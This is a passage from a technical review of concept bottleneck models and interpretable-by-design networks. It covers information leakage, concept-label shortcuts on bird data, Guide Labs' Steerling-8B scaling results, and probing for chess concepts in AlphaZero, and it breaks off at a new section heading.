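None of these steps requires joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained detectors for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was true of any remaining image, so the concept labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They froze the detectors and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the detectors' two soft outputs. It was right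 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors were not trained on odd-or-even labels, but their outputs still varied with the shape of the digit.

Joint training can make leakage much worse. In another of their tests, a model had to say whether at least two of three random numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of the numbers. Those two settle the answer if they have the same sign, but otherwise it depends on the third, so a model limited to the two true concepts can be right at most 75% of the time. A jointly trained model with two concept units was right more than 90% of the time, so the units must have carried information about the missing number.

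*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result on the knee x-rays, using models trained with one concept each. The true value of the tenth concept, used alone, predicts the grade with an error of 0.80. An independently trained model with only that concept had an error of 0.79, as expected if it used no other information. A jointly trained one had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. Someone who assumed that the joint model's prediction relied only on that clinical concept would greatly overestimate how informative the concept is.

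### Random words as concepts

If soft values leak information regardless of what the concepts are called, then enough meaningless concepts should work too. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. To make a random concept, they multiplied each pixel's brightness by a random number, added up the results and labelled the image "true" if the total fell below a random threshold. A network again classified each digit as odd or even.

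| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network using the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. With 100 soft values, the model recovered most of that accuracy from meaningless concepts. Hard values helped less, and adding more of them soon made little difference, but their 78% accuracy was still far above chance.

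The case is simpler when the concept layer and the rule are both linear, as they are in many models built on CLIP. Suppose the backbone represents an image as two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and an ordinary classifier uses the score 4z₁ + 2z₂. If a designer inserts two nonsense concepts, a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂, the rule can reproduce the original score exactly as 3a + b. This works whatever the concepts are named, because two weighted sums of two numbers are enough to recover both numbers, as long as neither sum is a multiple of the other.

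Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Let the backbone produce d numbers, let the concept layer take k random weighted sums of them, and let w be the weights of any linear classifier on the original d numbers. A linear rule on the random concepts can imitate that classifier with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d,

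where λ_max measures how widely the backbone's features vary. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as features. The larger versions of CLIP describe an image with 768 numbers, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even one phrase per class would give more concepts than features. This may be why the concept layer in *Language in a Bottle* cost nothing, since a layer of that size need not discard any information.

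Tapli and colleagues built linear concept models for ImageNet100 from random strings such as "yeoxs" and from words on Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Both models were more than 85% accurate. Replacing relevant concepts with these made almost no difference to accuracy, because the model's two linear layers are equivalent to one.

To fix this, they inserted a non-linear step, which sets negative values to zero, inside the concept detector. The concept list then mattered, and replacing it with random words lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, to about 60%. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. The non-linear step prevents the exact algebraic shortcut, but soft scores for random words still carry a good deal of information about the image.

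Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that a designer can run before training. A vision-language model scores each image against every phrase, and the check measures how evenly the scores are spread over the 100 best-matching phrases. A relevant list should concentrate the scores on a few phrases and get a low value, while a perfectly even spread gives 4.61. On ImageNet100, the relevant list got 3.66 and the Roman law list got 4.50. On the birds, the human-chosen attributes, which are the most widely used concept list in the field, got 4.31, only slightly below the 4.49 for Roman law.

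Another defence is to limit how many concepts each answer can use. Srivastava and colleagues measure this by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. Their model gets its concept labels from an object detector that has to find each concept in the image, which removes entries such as "loud music" that an earlier list had included. With five effective concepts per class, it outperformed earlier models by 4.27% to 51.09%. The wide range suggests that some of the earlier models had relied heavily on adding up many concepts.

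### What closing the leak costs

Rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 removes differences such as that between 0.73 and 0.95. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) supports this remedy for leakage with a test on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Soft values still gave high accuracy, but hard values lowered it to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues warn, however, that hard values may also leak. Their random concepts show that enough yes-or-no values can together describe an image quite well, even if each reveals little.

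Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a different remedy. They point out that ordinary training rewards each unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. They add a penalty, weighted by γ, that pulls a unit's value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Two birds with the same label then get nearly the same value, even if their wing bars look different.

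To test for leakage, they deliberately gave their models incomplete concept lists.

| Dataset | Concepts supplied | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model | With the strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (name the shape) | The object's colour and size | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 64 of 143 phrases | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 12 of 27 groups of attributes | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
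| Animals with Attributes 2 | 20 of 85 attributes | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The ordinary concept bottleneck models lost almost no accuracy even when more than half of the concepts were missing. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn objects, the model named every shape correctly although its only concepts were colour and size. With the strictest penalty, accuracy fell to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The unpenalised model's perfect accuracy therefore suggests that its concept layer restricted it very little.

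The losses on photographs were much smaller, between about 2 and 4 points, and the detectors recognised the named concepts almost as well as before. But the penalty didn't remove all of the leakage. On CIFAR-10, the concept values originally removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the missing phrases, and 17.6% with the strictest penalty. The loss of about 3 points there therefore shows very little about how much a model would lose if the layer really confined it to its concepts.

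Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy is not a defect, because the model has stopped relying on information outside its concepts. They describe the change fairly, but a user who wants a legible model, with concept names that can be trusted, has to accept the lower accuracy.

### Bird labels that identify the species

The bird results have a further problem that neither rounding nor a penalty can fix. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species' list of labels is unique, so it works as a code for that species. A detector that recognised the species by any means could output its code and score 100% on every concept, even if it didn't use the features those concepts describe.

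CUB, the standard bird dataset, also contains the original labels that one annotator gave each photograph. These agree with the species-wide labels only about 82% of the time, often because a leg or tail is out of view. The concept models in the audit matched the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. A detector that relied only on what is visible should not match them that often, so much of the models' apparent skill must come from recognising the species. Rounding the concept scores doesn't remove this species information, because the species-wide labels are already zeros and ones. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a jointly trained model, the accuracy of a simple classifier using them fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

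They then tested how well a classifier can identify species from the concepts alone. Given the human-assigned concept labels for each photograph, their best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while published concept models score over 70%. A model using only the concepts could score higher than 37.5%, because a single paid worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a good detector may notice shades of colour that a yes-or-no label can't record. Even so, the noise would have to be severe to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

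To find the source of the extra accuracy, the audit limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. With an ordinary ResNet-50, which processes the whole bird, a simple classifier using only the concept scores reached 72% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43% when each score depended on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and to 32% and 16% with patches of 17 and 9 pixels. Some of this drop occurred because a small patch can't show the shape of a bird, which makes concepts harder to detect. But with the 33-pixel patches the detectors still matched 90% of the concept labels, so poorer detection probably explains only part of the 29-point drop.

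Even the small patches were often on the wrong part of the bird. In models trained on species-wide labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly depended on the bird's head, which is a good guide to the species. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced this, but the scores for tail and leg concepts still rarely depended on the tail or leg. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen hints of the problem in 2021, when their maps of the pixels that influenced the "wing pattern" concept covered the whole bird.

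The audit also tested a concept embedding model, a popular variant that stores a list of numbers for each concept alongside its score. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described, the model changed its answer in 19% of cases. The concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person watching the scores would have had almost no warning that the evidence was gone.

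These findings also weaken the case for correcting a bird classifier's concepts by hand. Koh and colleagues corrected the model with species-wide labels, so each correction supplied more of the species' code. They replaced a value only when the relevant body part was visible, and they acknowledged that the results were optimistic. A birdwatcher who reported what she saw in one photograph would sometimes contradict the code, and the model might then do worse.

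### A concept layer that restricts without costing

The knee x-rays are the best evidence that a model with a concept layer can stay accurate without leaking. The independently trained model was as accurate as the standard one (0.435 against 0.441), and in the single-concept tests such models did about as well as the true concept values allowed. Each x-ray also had its own concept labels, so the labels did not simply encode the answer. As far as these tests can show, the layer restricted the model without making it less accurate.

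This is probably because radiologists use much the same concepts to grade the severity of arthritis. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the true values of all ten concepts predict the grade with an error of only 0.16. The list is therefore close to a sufficient concept set, and most of the model's error of about 0.42 comes from detectors that misread the x-ray. Those detectors can improve with more data and computation, so the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect this concept layer to fall behind. But few tasks are like this one, where doctors had already defined the grade in terms of concepts. Bird species, for example, were never defined by a list of 112 attributes.

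A fair test on other tasks would use the same backbone and training images for every model. Tapli and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 71.95% for the label-free model, 83.97% for *Language in a Bottle* and 81.56% for their own model, but the three use different backbones, so the ranking is weak evidence about the concept layers. The test should also match the number of concepts that contribute to each answer, because even nonsense concepts give high accuracy when there are enough of them. The models should all use either hard or soft concept values, and their concept labels should all describe either each photograph or only its class. Running the same procedure with an equally long list of random words then gives an estimate of how much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the concepts' names.

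Tapli and colleagues come closest to showing how the gap changes as the backbone improves. They tested four backbones on ImageNet100. The results below use concept scores from SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP. With SigLIP, the ResNet-50 gap was about 1 point, compared with 6 points for the vision-language model used in their main tests.

| Backbone | Linear probe | Concept model | Gap in points | Extra errors |
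|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.18 | 14% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 91.74% | 0.98 | 13% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 0.42 | 7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.42 | 12% |

The gap narrowed as the backbones got better, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. The proportional change is smaller, since the concept model made roughly a tenth more errors than the linear probe with most backbones. All of these models used soft values, and Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need checking for leakage. Their random-word test used only ResNet-50. If random words also do better with a stronger backbone, the narrowing gap may reflect richer features leaking through the layer rather than better use of the concepts.

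## What does a concept layer cost a language model as it is scaled up?

Language models are better than image classifiers for testing whether a concept layer hurts performance more as a model grows, because developers often train one design at many sizes and measure how its loss falls. Guide Labs did this while developing Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The company reports that its concept layer reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with size. But Steerling can also predict through unnamed features, so the result is little evidence of how much performance a model would lose by depending on the named ones.

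### A list of 33,732 concepts

A general-purpose language model needs a far longer list than a bird classifier, so Guide Labs built one with Atlas, an automated pipeline that works as follows:

1. Take 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks. Most chunks are about 150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. Have a language model tag each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases about its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
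3. Group similar tags into 80,000 clusters, and discard the roughly 17,000 that a language model rates as incoherent.
4. Have the language model name each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates.
5. Train a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts, and use it to label the 11 billion chunks in the full training collection.

Most of the concepts are topics, such as "Infant feeding nutrition" and "Fire behavior and resistance". About 126 of the 33,732 labels come from separate short lists covering tone, alignment and references to demographic groups.

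Atlas removes much of the handwork at issue in the bitter lesson. Nobody had to think of each concept, and a larger run could produce a longer list. However, Guide Labs fixed the list before training Steerling.

The company also checked whether people could recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of the chunks that shared a label, and tried to name the idea behind them. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. In a second test, annotators rated how well different names for 34 concepts fitted the words, without knowing who had written each name. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. The pipeline's names therefore seem about as good as human-written ones, although the test covered only 0.1% of the list.

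The labels on the training text are less reliable. A language model rated how relevant the automatically assigned concepts were to new chunks of text, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

Even with perfect labels, these concepts would not be enough to predict text. In "Alice likes ice …", a concept such as "Dessert" makes both "cream" and "cake" more likely, but only the word "ice" shows which should come next. Choosing between "is" and "are" depends on grammar, which a list of topics hardly covers. A language model with only these concepts would write poor sentences, so Steerling also has other features.

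### How Steerling splits a prediction

An ordinary transformer turns the text into a hidden state h for each position, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in a model of Steerling's size. An output layer then uses h to compute a score for every token that could appear there. Between these two steps, Steerling's concept module splits the hidden state into a sum:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first term, k̂, is a weighted sum of the named concepts' embeddings. Each embedding is a learned list of 4,096 numbers, and its weight is the concept's activation, which is between 0 and 1. The term û is the same kind of sum for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model forms during training and which aren't named in advance. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

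The output layer is linear, so the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·w_y + û·w_y + ε·w_y,

where w_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token.

Suppose "cream" has a score of 5.0, and "Dessert" is the only active named concept. "Dessert" would add 2.0 to the score at full activation, but its activation is 0.8, so it adds 1.6. The unknown concepts add 2.6 and the residual adds 0.8. A user can work out that switching "Dessert" off will lower the score to 3.4 if the other two terms stay fixed. An ordinary language model has no built-in named part that a user can switch off like this.

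The way the residual is defined makes the split exact, however good or bad the concepts are. If the detector had wrongly given "Dessert" an activation of 0, the residual would have been 2.4 and the score would still have been 5.0. Guide Labs notes in an appendix that the three terms always add up to the original h. Unless someone intervenes, the output layer therefore receives exactly what it would have without the split.

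Steerling differs greatly from a concept bottleneck model for birds, whose rule receives only the concept values, because it has two side channels, the unknown concepts and the residual. The concept module can still affect performance by changing what the network learns, since training includes a concept loss and randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model relies on it less.

The concept loss is fairly easy to satisfy. Labels apply to whole chunks, so training only asks whether a concept appears somewhere among a chunk's tokens. If kₜ is the concept's activation at token t, the model's probability for the chunk is

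1 − ∏ₜ(1 − kₜ).

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens combine to give 0.78. But in a chunk of 150 tokens, an activation of only 0.02 on every token gives 0.95. The model can therefore get the label right without identifying which words express the concept.

### The scaling study

To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module. Autoregressive models, the usual kind, predict the next token. Diffusion models, which include Steerling, learn to fill in tokens that training has hidden. For each of the four resulting families, the company chose four computing budgets, trained several sizes of model at each, and estimated the best size P and the lowest loss L for each budget C. It then fitted power laws:

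P(C) ∝ C^α_P and L(C) ∝ C^α_L.

With an exponent α_L of −0.060, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.060), or 0.87, a fall of 13%. The table gives the fitted values, including the floor of each loss curve, with 90% intervals in brackets. Autoregressive and diffusion losses measure different things, so only comparisons within each pair are meaningful.

| Family | Size exponent α_P | Loss exponent α_L | Fitted floor |
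|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.571 to 0.707) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

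The "small, fixed scaling offset" that Guide Labs claims is the shift in these exponents. "Fixed" is confusing here, because the gap between two models' losses changes with computation when their loss exponents differ. In this case the gap shrinks, so an autoregressive concept model whose loss is 5% higher than its ordinary counterpart's at one budget would have a loss only about 2.6% higher with ten times the computation.

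Much of this apparently favorable result for concept layers may come from the setup. Every model used the same concept list, regardless of size. Adding the concept module to the smallest ordinary network raised its parameter count from 9.2 million to 82.8 million. By Guide Labs' formula, the module accounts for about two-thirds of the computation per token at that size, but only about 9% in a network with 1.5 billion parameters. The concept models would therefore catch up as they grew even if the concepts never became more useful. The company itself says that this overhead probably makes the loss exponents look too steep.

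The fitted floors are also hard to believe. In both pairs the floor is lower with concepts, which would mean that concept models eventually outperform ordinary ones. The labels might help a little, since they pass on some of what larger language models know, but that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.7. The budgets were probably too small to show where the losses level off.

The study's appendix lists target compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, though Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Models with and without concepts had similar budgets only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, so the direct comparison covers a factor of ten.

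The size exponent, α_P, is uncertain too. Adding concepts raised it for autoregressive models and lowered it for diffusion models. For diffusion models with concepts, the appendix gives α_P as 0.686 in the text but 0.503 in the table beside it.

The increase in loss from the concept layer appears only in charts of the fitted curves, without a figure for its size. Even a small increase could matter. With a loss exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is 1% higher needs about 18% more computation to close the gap, and one whose loss is 5% higher needs about 2.3 times as much. The computation budgets also leave out labelling the text. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, running the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2% of the computation used to train Steerling.

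Steerling itself was a test of the fitted curve, since its training took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest run in the study. The curve predicted a loss of 2.61 and the measured loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than predicted. That is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, especially as Steerling's training data differed from the smaller models'. But it shows only that a concept model's loss is predictable, not how much the concepts affect the loss at this size. Measuring that would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without concepts, and Guide Labs doesn't report one.

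### Steerling against other open models

Guide Labs instead compares Steerling with other developers' models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The seven tests include HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two of the seven are mathematics tests. The first column below gives the published averages, and the others give separate averages for the mathematics tests and the remaining five.

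| Model | All seven tests | Five other tests | Two mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | 35.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 43.3 |

Steerling's overall average is about 11% below the average of the other six models. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics score. Its developers added mathematics to the training data after finding the model weak at it. On the other five tests, Steerling has the lowest average of the seven.

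Steerling's lower scores may have nothing to do with its concept module. Less computation would lower them by itself, and the developers also made an unrelated mistake by hiding an increasing share of the tokens as training went on. Once that share passed one half, accuracy on MMLU fell by about a quarter from its peak. A further 150 billion tokens of training, with a better schedule and more mathematics and code, raised it from 29.8% to 46.4%. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can reach the level of older open models, but not how much better Steerling would have been without one.

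### Training without the residual

The most informative experiment for the bitter lesson is a small one in an appendix. Guide Labs trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 30 billion tokens, one with the residual and one without. The version without the residual had a clearly higher loss throughout, and its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at around 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the other version. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the improvement over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this drop in performance, and because it did not know how the drop would change in larger models.

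The version without the residual still had all of its unknown concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance would drop with only named ones. That drop would probably be larger than the one from removing the residual. None of the seven ablations (experiments that change one part of the design) used a model trained on named concepts alone.

The result also seems to conflict with the company's earlier work. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a version of the module with no residual. They trained models of three sizes with and without the module, found that average benchmark scores were almost the same, and called interpretability a "fixed tax".

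The module may reduce performance more in the 2026 design than in the 2025 design because a change in how it stores unknown concepts restricts the model more. The 2025 design gives each unknown concept its own embedding, and there are far more of these concepts than there are numbers in the hidden state. Such a layer can reproduce almost any hidden state, much as enough random words can reproduce an image classifier's features, so it hardly restricts the model. The 2026 design saves memory by compressing the unknown embeddings, which confines their combined contribution to 256 dimensions, while the hidden state in the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 2,304. Without a residual, everything outside those 256 dimensions has to come from named concepts.

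At 8 billion parameters the residual appears to matter less. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, states that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The software's page on PyPI, a public library of Python packages, calls the residual a "small correction term". However, removing it after training is a different experiment from training without it, and the unknown concepts remained available in both.

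### How much the named concepts contribute

Guide Labs measures how far Steerling relies on its concept module with a figure called concept contribution. For each token it takes the sizes of the three parts of the score, ignoring their signs, and calculates the share that does not come from the residual:

(|k̂·w_y| + |û·w_y|) / (|k̂·w_y| + |û·w_y| + |ε·w_y|).

The finished model's published average of 87.6% combines named and unknown concepts, so the named ones could contribute a lot or very little. In the "cream" example, the combined figure would be 84% (4.2/5.0), but the named concept accounts for only 32% (1.6/5.0). At each position the model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unknown ones.

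Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the named concepts add 6 to a score, the unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The final score is 2, and the residual supplies half of it, but the concept contribution is (6 + 5)/12, or 92%.

A separate measure, called "known concept alignment", tests whether the concepts' names are accurate. The output layer shows which tokens a concept's embedding makes most likely, and a language model rates how well those tokens match the concept's name on a scale from 1 to 5. An embedding for academic publishing that favours "Penguin" and "ISBN" should score well. Steerling averages 3.77, between "partially represent" and "mostly represent".

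Another ablation shows how easily the concept names can lose their meaning. During training, the program sometimes replaces the model's predicted concept values with the correct labels, much as independent training does for image classifiers. Guide Labs compared a model that kept receiving the correct labels half of the time with one whose labels it phased out early. The two performed equally well on the capability tests, but alignment reached about 3.7 in the first and stalled near 2.6 in the second.

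This directly supports the argument's claim that training will bypass a concept layer. Training to predict text did little to keep the model's concepts close to their names, and a developer who watched only the benchmarks would not have noticed the difference. The model with better names performed just as well, so accurate names need not reduce performance. However, both models had side channels, so neither had to rely on the names. During the final 150 billion tokens of Steerling's training, the developers phased out the correct labels completely, and alignment stayed at about 3.8. Concepts that a model has already learned can therefore stay aligned with their names for a while without the labels.

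Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that measures of interpretability improve as models grow. Larger models recognised the labelled concepts better and separated named from unknown concepts more cleanly, and more training data improved alignment. But the evidence for alignment is mixed. When the company fitted alignment against computation for diffusion models, it estimated a ceiling of 3.92, with an interval from about 3.8 to the maximum of 5. In Steerling's main training run, alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third and then fell, even though the model was still training on new data.

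The announcement also reports that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, which is the probability that an example with a concept gets a higher score than one without it. The list of known concepts is so long that, if the same rate held among the concepts for a single chunk, about 1,300 absent concepts would on average score higher than one that was present.

### Does changing a concept change the text?

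Legibility also requires that people can predict what changing a concept will do. Steerling's exact split gives the immediate change in each token's score, but a user usually wants to change what the model writes over several sentences. To do this, Guide Labs adds a concept's embedding to the hidden state in earlier layers. Later layers process the altered state, so the simple addition in the "cream" example no longer gives the full effect.

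The company tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts after the main training run. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read.

| Method | Concept expressed | Quality of text | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's embedding | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
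| Adding the embedding, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, adding the embedding made the concept more prominent but the writing much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The further training included short phases in which the model practised responding to added concepts, which helped without lowering benchmark scores. But the combined score only reached the level that ordinary prompting had achieved with the earlier version. A concept layer gives people another way to control a model, but these results do not show that it works better than prompting.

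*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether steering Steerling's concepts could correct its errors, alongside work on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The paper concludes that methods of this kind cannot correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. It describes all 33,732 of Steerling's concepts as medical, but only about 8% fall under medicine, so most may have been irrelevant to the task. The experiment also doesn't measure how the concept module affects the model's overall performance. Comparing Steerling's accuracy with Qwen's would not isolate that effect, because the two models also differ in their training data and other parts of their design.

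On LessWrong, *simulus shortform* raised the more basic doubt that training concept values to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The algebra partly supports this. Without intervention, any error in the concept values changes the residual by an equal and opposite amount, so the output stays the same. Editing a concept value has an effect only if the program keeps the old residual. Fully answering the objection would require removing the unknown concepts and the residual together and measuring what the model could still do.

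### Narrower models and sparse ones

Concept layers have worked well on narrower language tasks, where a short list of concepts can cover most of what matters. Sun and colleagues built concept bottlenecks for sorting reviews and news stories. According to Guide Labs, the group used ChatGPT to define the concepts, which for news included categories such as sport and business. Their classifiers came within about a percentage point of ordinary models' accuracy, but recognising a sports story requires far less information than writing one. When the same group built a model that generated text, they added an unnamed layer beside the concepts and trained it not to carry information about those concepts.

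Aya Ismail, who co-wrote the 2025 post, had earlier worked on concept models for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a model can learn to fill in missing ones much as Steerling fills in missing words. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and about 700 named concepts, and the concept models predicted amino acids about as well as ordinary protein models. Many of the concepts were physical properties, such as how strongly a protein repels water, which a program can calculate from the sequence. The labels were therefore much more reliable than topics assigned to web pages. But the protein models also had an unnamed channel for whatever the concepts left out, so their performance doesn't show that the named list was sufficient either.

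In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make language models easier to understand without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit was connected to only a few others. After training, they worked out what the parts did. They looked for the smallest set of connections that could still do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and the researchers could follow some of them step by step.

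The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Some of that is because current chips handle scattered connections poorly, and larger sparse models did offer a better trade-off between ability and simplicity. The designers gave the models no list of human concepts, so an incomplete list can't explain the extra computation. A network that people can follow may need more computation even when training finds all of its concepts.

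## Do trained models arrive at human concepts without being given them?

How much a concept layer limits a model depends partly on what the network would have learned without it. If ordinary training already produces something close to "spotted" or "black wing", tying units to those names limits the model little. It may also add little, because people could find and name the concepts after training. If the network relies on distinctions that have no names, a concept layer has to discard them or pass them on without labels.

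Finding a human concept inside a network does not show how much the network relies on it. The network might contain the concept without using it, or use it together with a great deal that nobody can name.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers and language models learn from material that people labelled or wrote, so finding human concepts in them is unsurprising. AlphaZero is a better test because it never saw a human game and plays at a superhuman level. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network.

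Many of the researchers' concepts were terms from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and mobility. They added 116 more specific concepts, such as whether a piece is pinned. Each concept is a formula that turns a position into a number, so a computer can label as many positions as needed.

AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and each one outputs 16,384 numbers for a position. For every concept and layer, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that tries to work out the concept's value from those numbers:

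predicted value = w · z + b,

where z is the layer's output, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so the probe could not do much computation of its own. For concepts with a range of values, the researchers measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

The board position determines each of these concepts, and by the data-processing inequality no layer can contain information that the input lacks. A high score for a later layer therefore means the network has put the concept into a form a simple probe can read. To check this, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and found that many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers.

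AlphaZero trained for a million steps. From step 64,000 onwards, a probe on the middle layers could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75, so its squared error was less than a quarter of what guessing the average would give. Many concepts began to emerge around step 32,000, and a second training run showed much the same pattern.

McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material (the value of each side's pieces) began to matter at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results, and his judgement fits them well. He thought that the version from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of material, which the version from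 step 16,000 lacked, and that the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety.

Some concepts were hard or impossible to read from any layer, and most of these involved pawns. The probe's design may partly explain this, since the penalty let it use only a few numbers and there are usually many pawns on the board. Threats were easiest to read from an early layer and much harder to read from later ones. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a more complicated form. A designer who put a concept layer just before the output would have found little sign of threats there.

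In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows a sequence of captures to its end before scoring the position, so its formula doesn't have to account for an imminent capture, but AlphaZero's network does. The concept people wrote for Stockfish was therefore close to what AlphaZero needed, but not the same.

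A probe can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept, because it may be detecting something else in the network that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why it is hard to test. Chess concepts are so entangled that changing one tends to change others, as when moving a pinned queen to safety exposes the king to check. The positions used for probing also came from human games, so the probes show less about the unusual positions that AlphaZero reaches on its own.

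These concepts also follow closely from the rules. Any strong player has to know whether a queen is in danger, whatever they learned from. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a network will find the human concepts a task requires, but weaker evidence that it will find concepts people use out of habit or convenience.

AlphaZero also learned things that people had not. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from its network without naming them beforehand, and kept those that another program could learn and that were new compared with human play. Since no words existed for these concepts, the researchers illustrated them with chess puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters got better at such puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters would have left these concepts out of a list of their own, but they could learn them once someone had found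 them, so a concept that has no name yet can still become understandable to people.

### Unspoken words in language models

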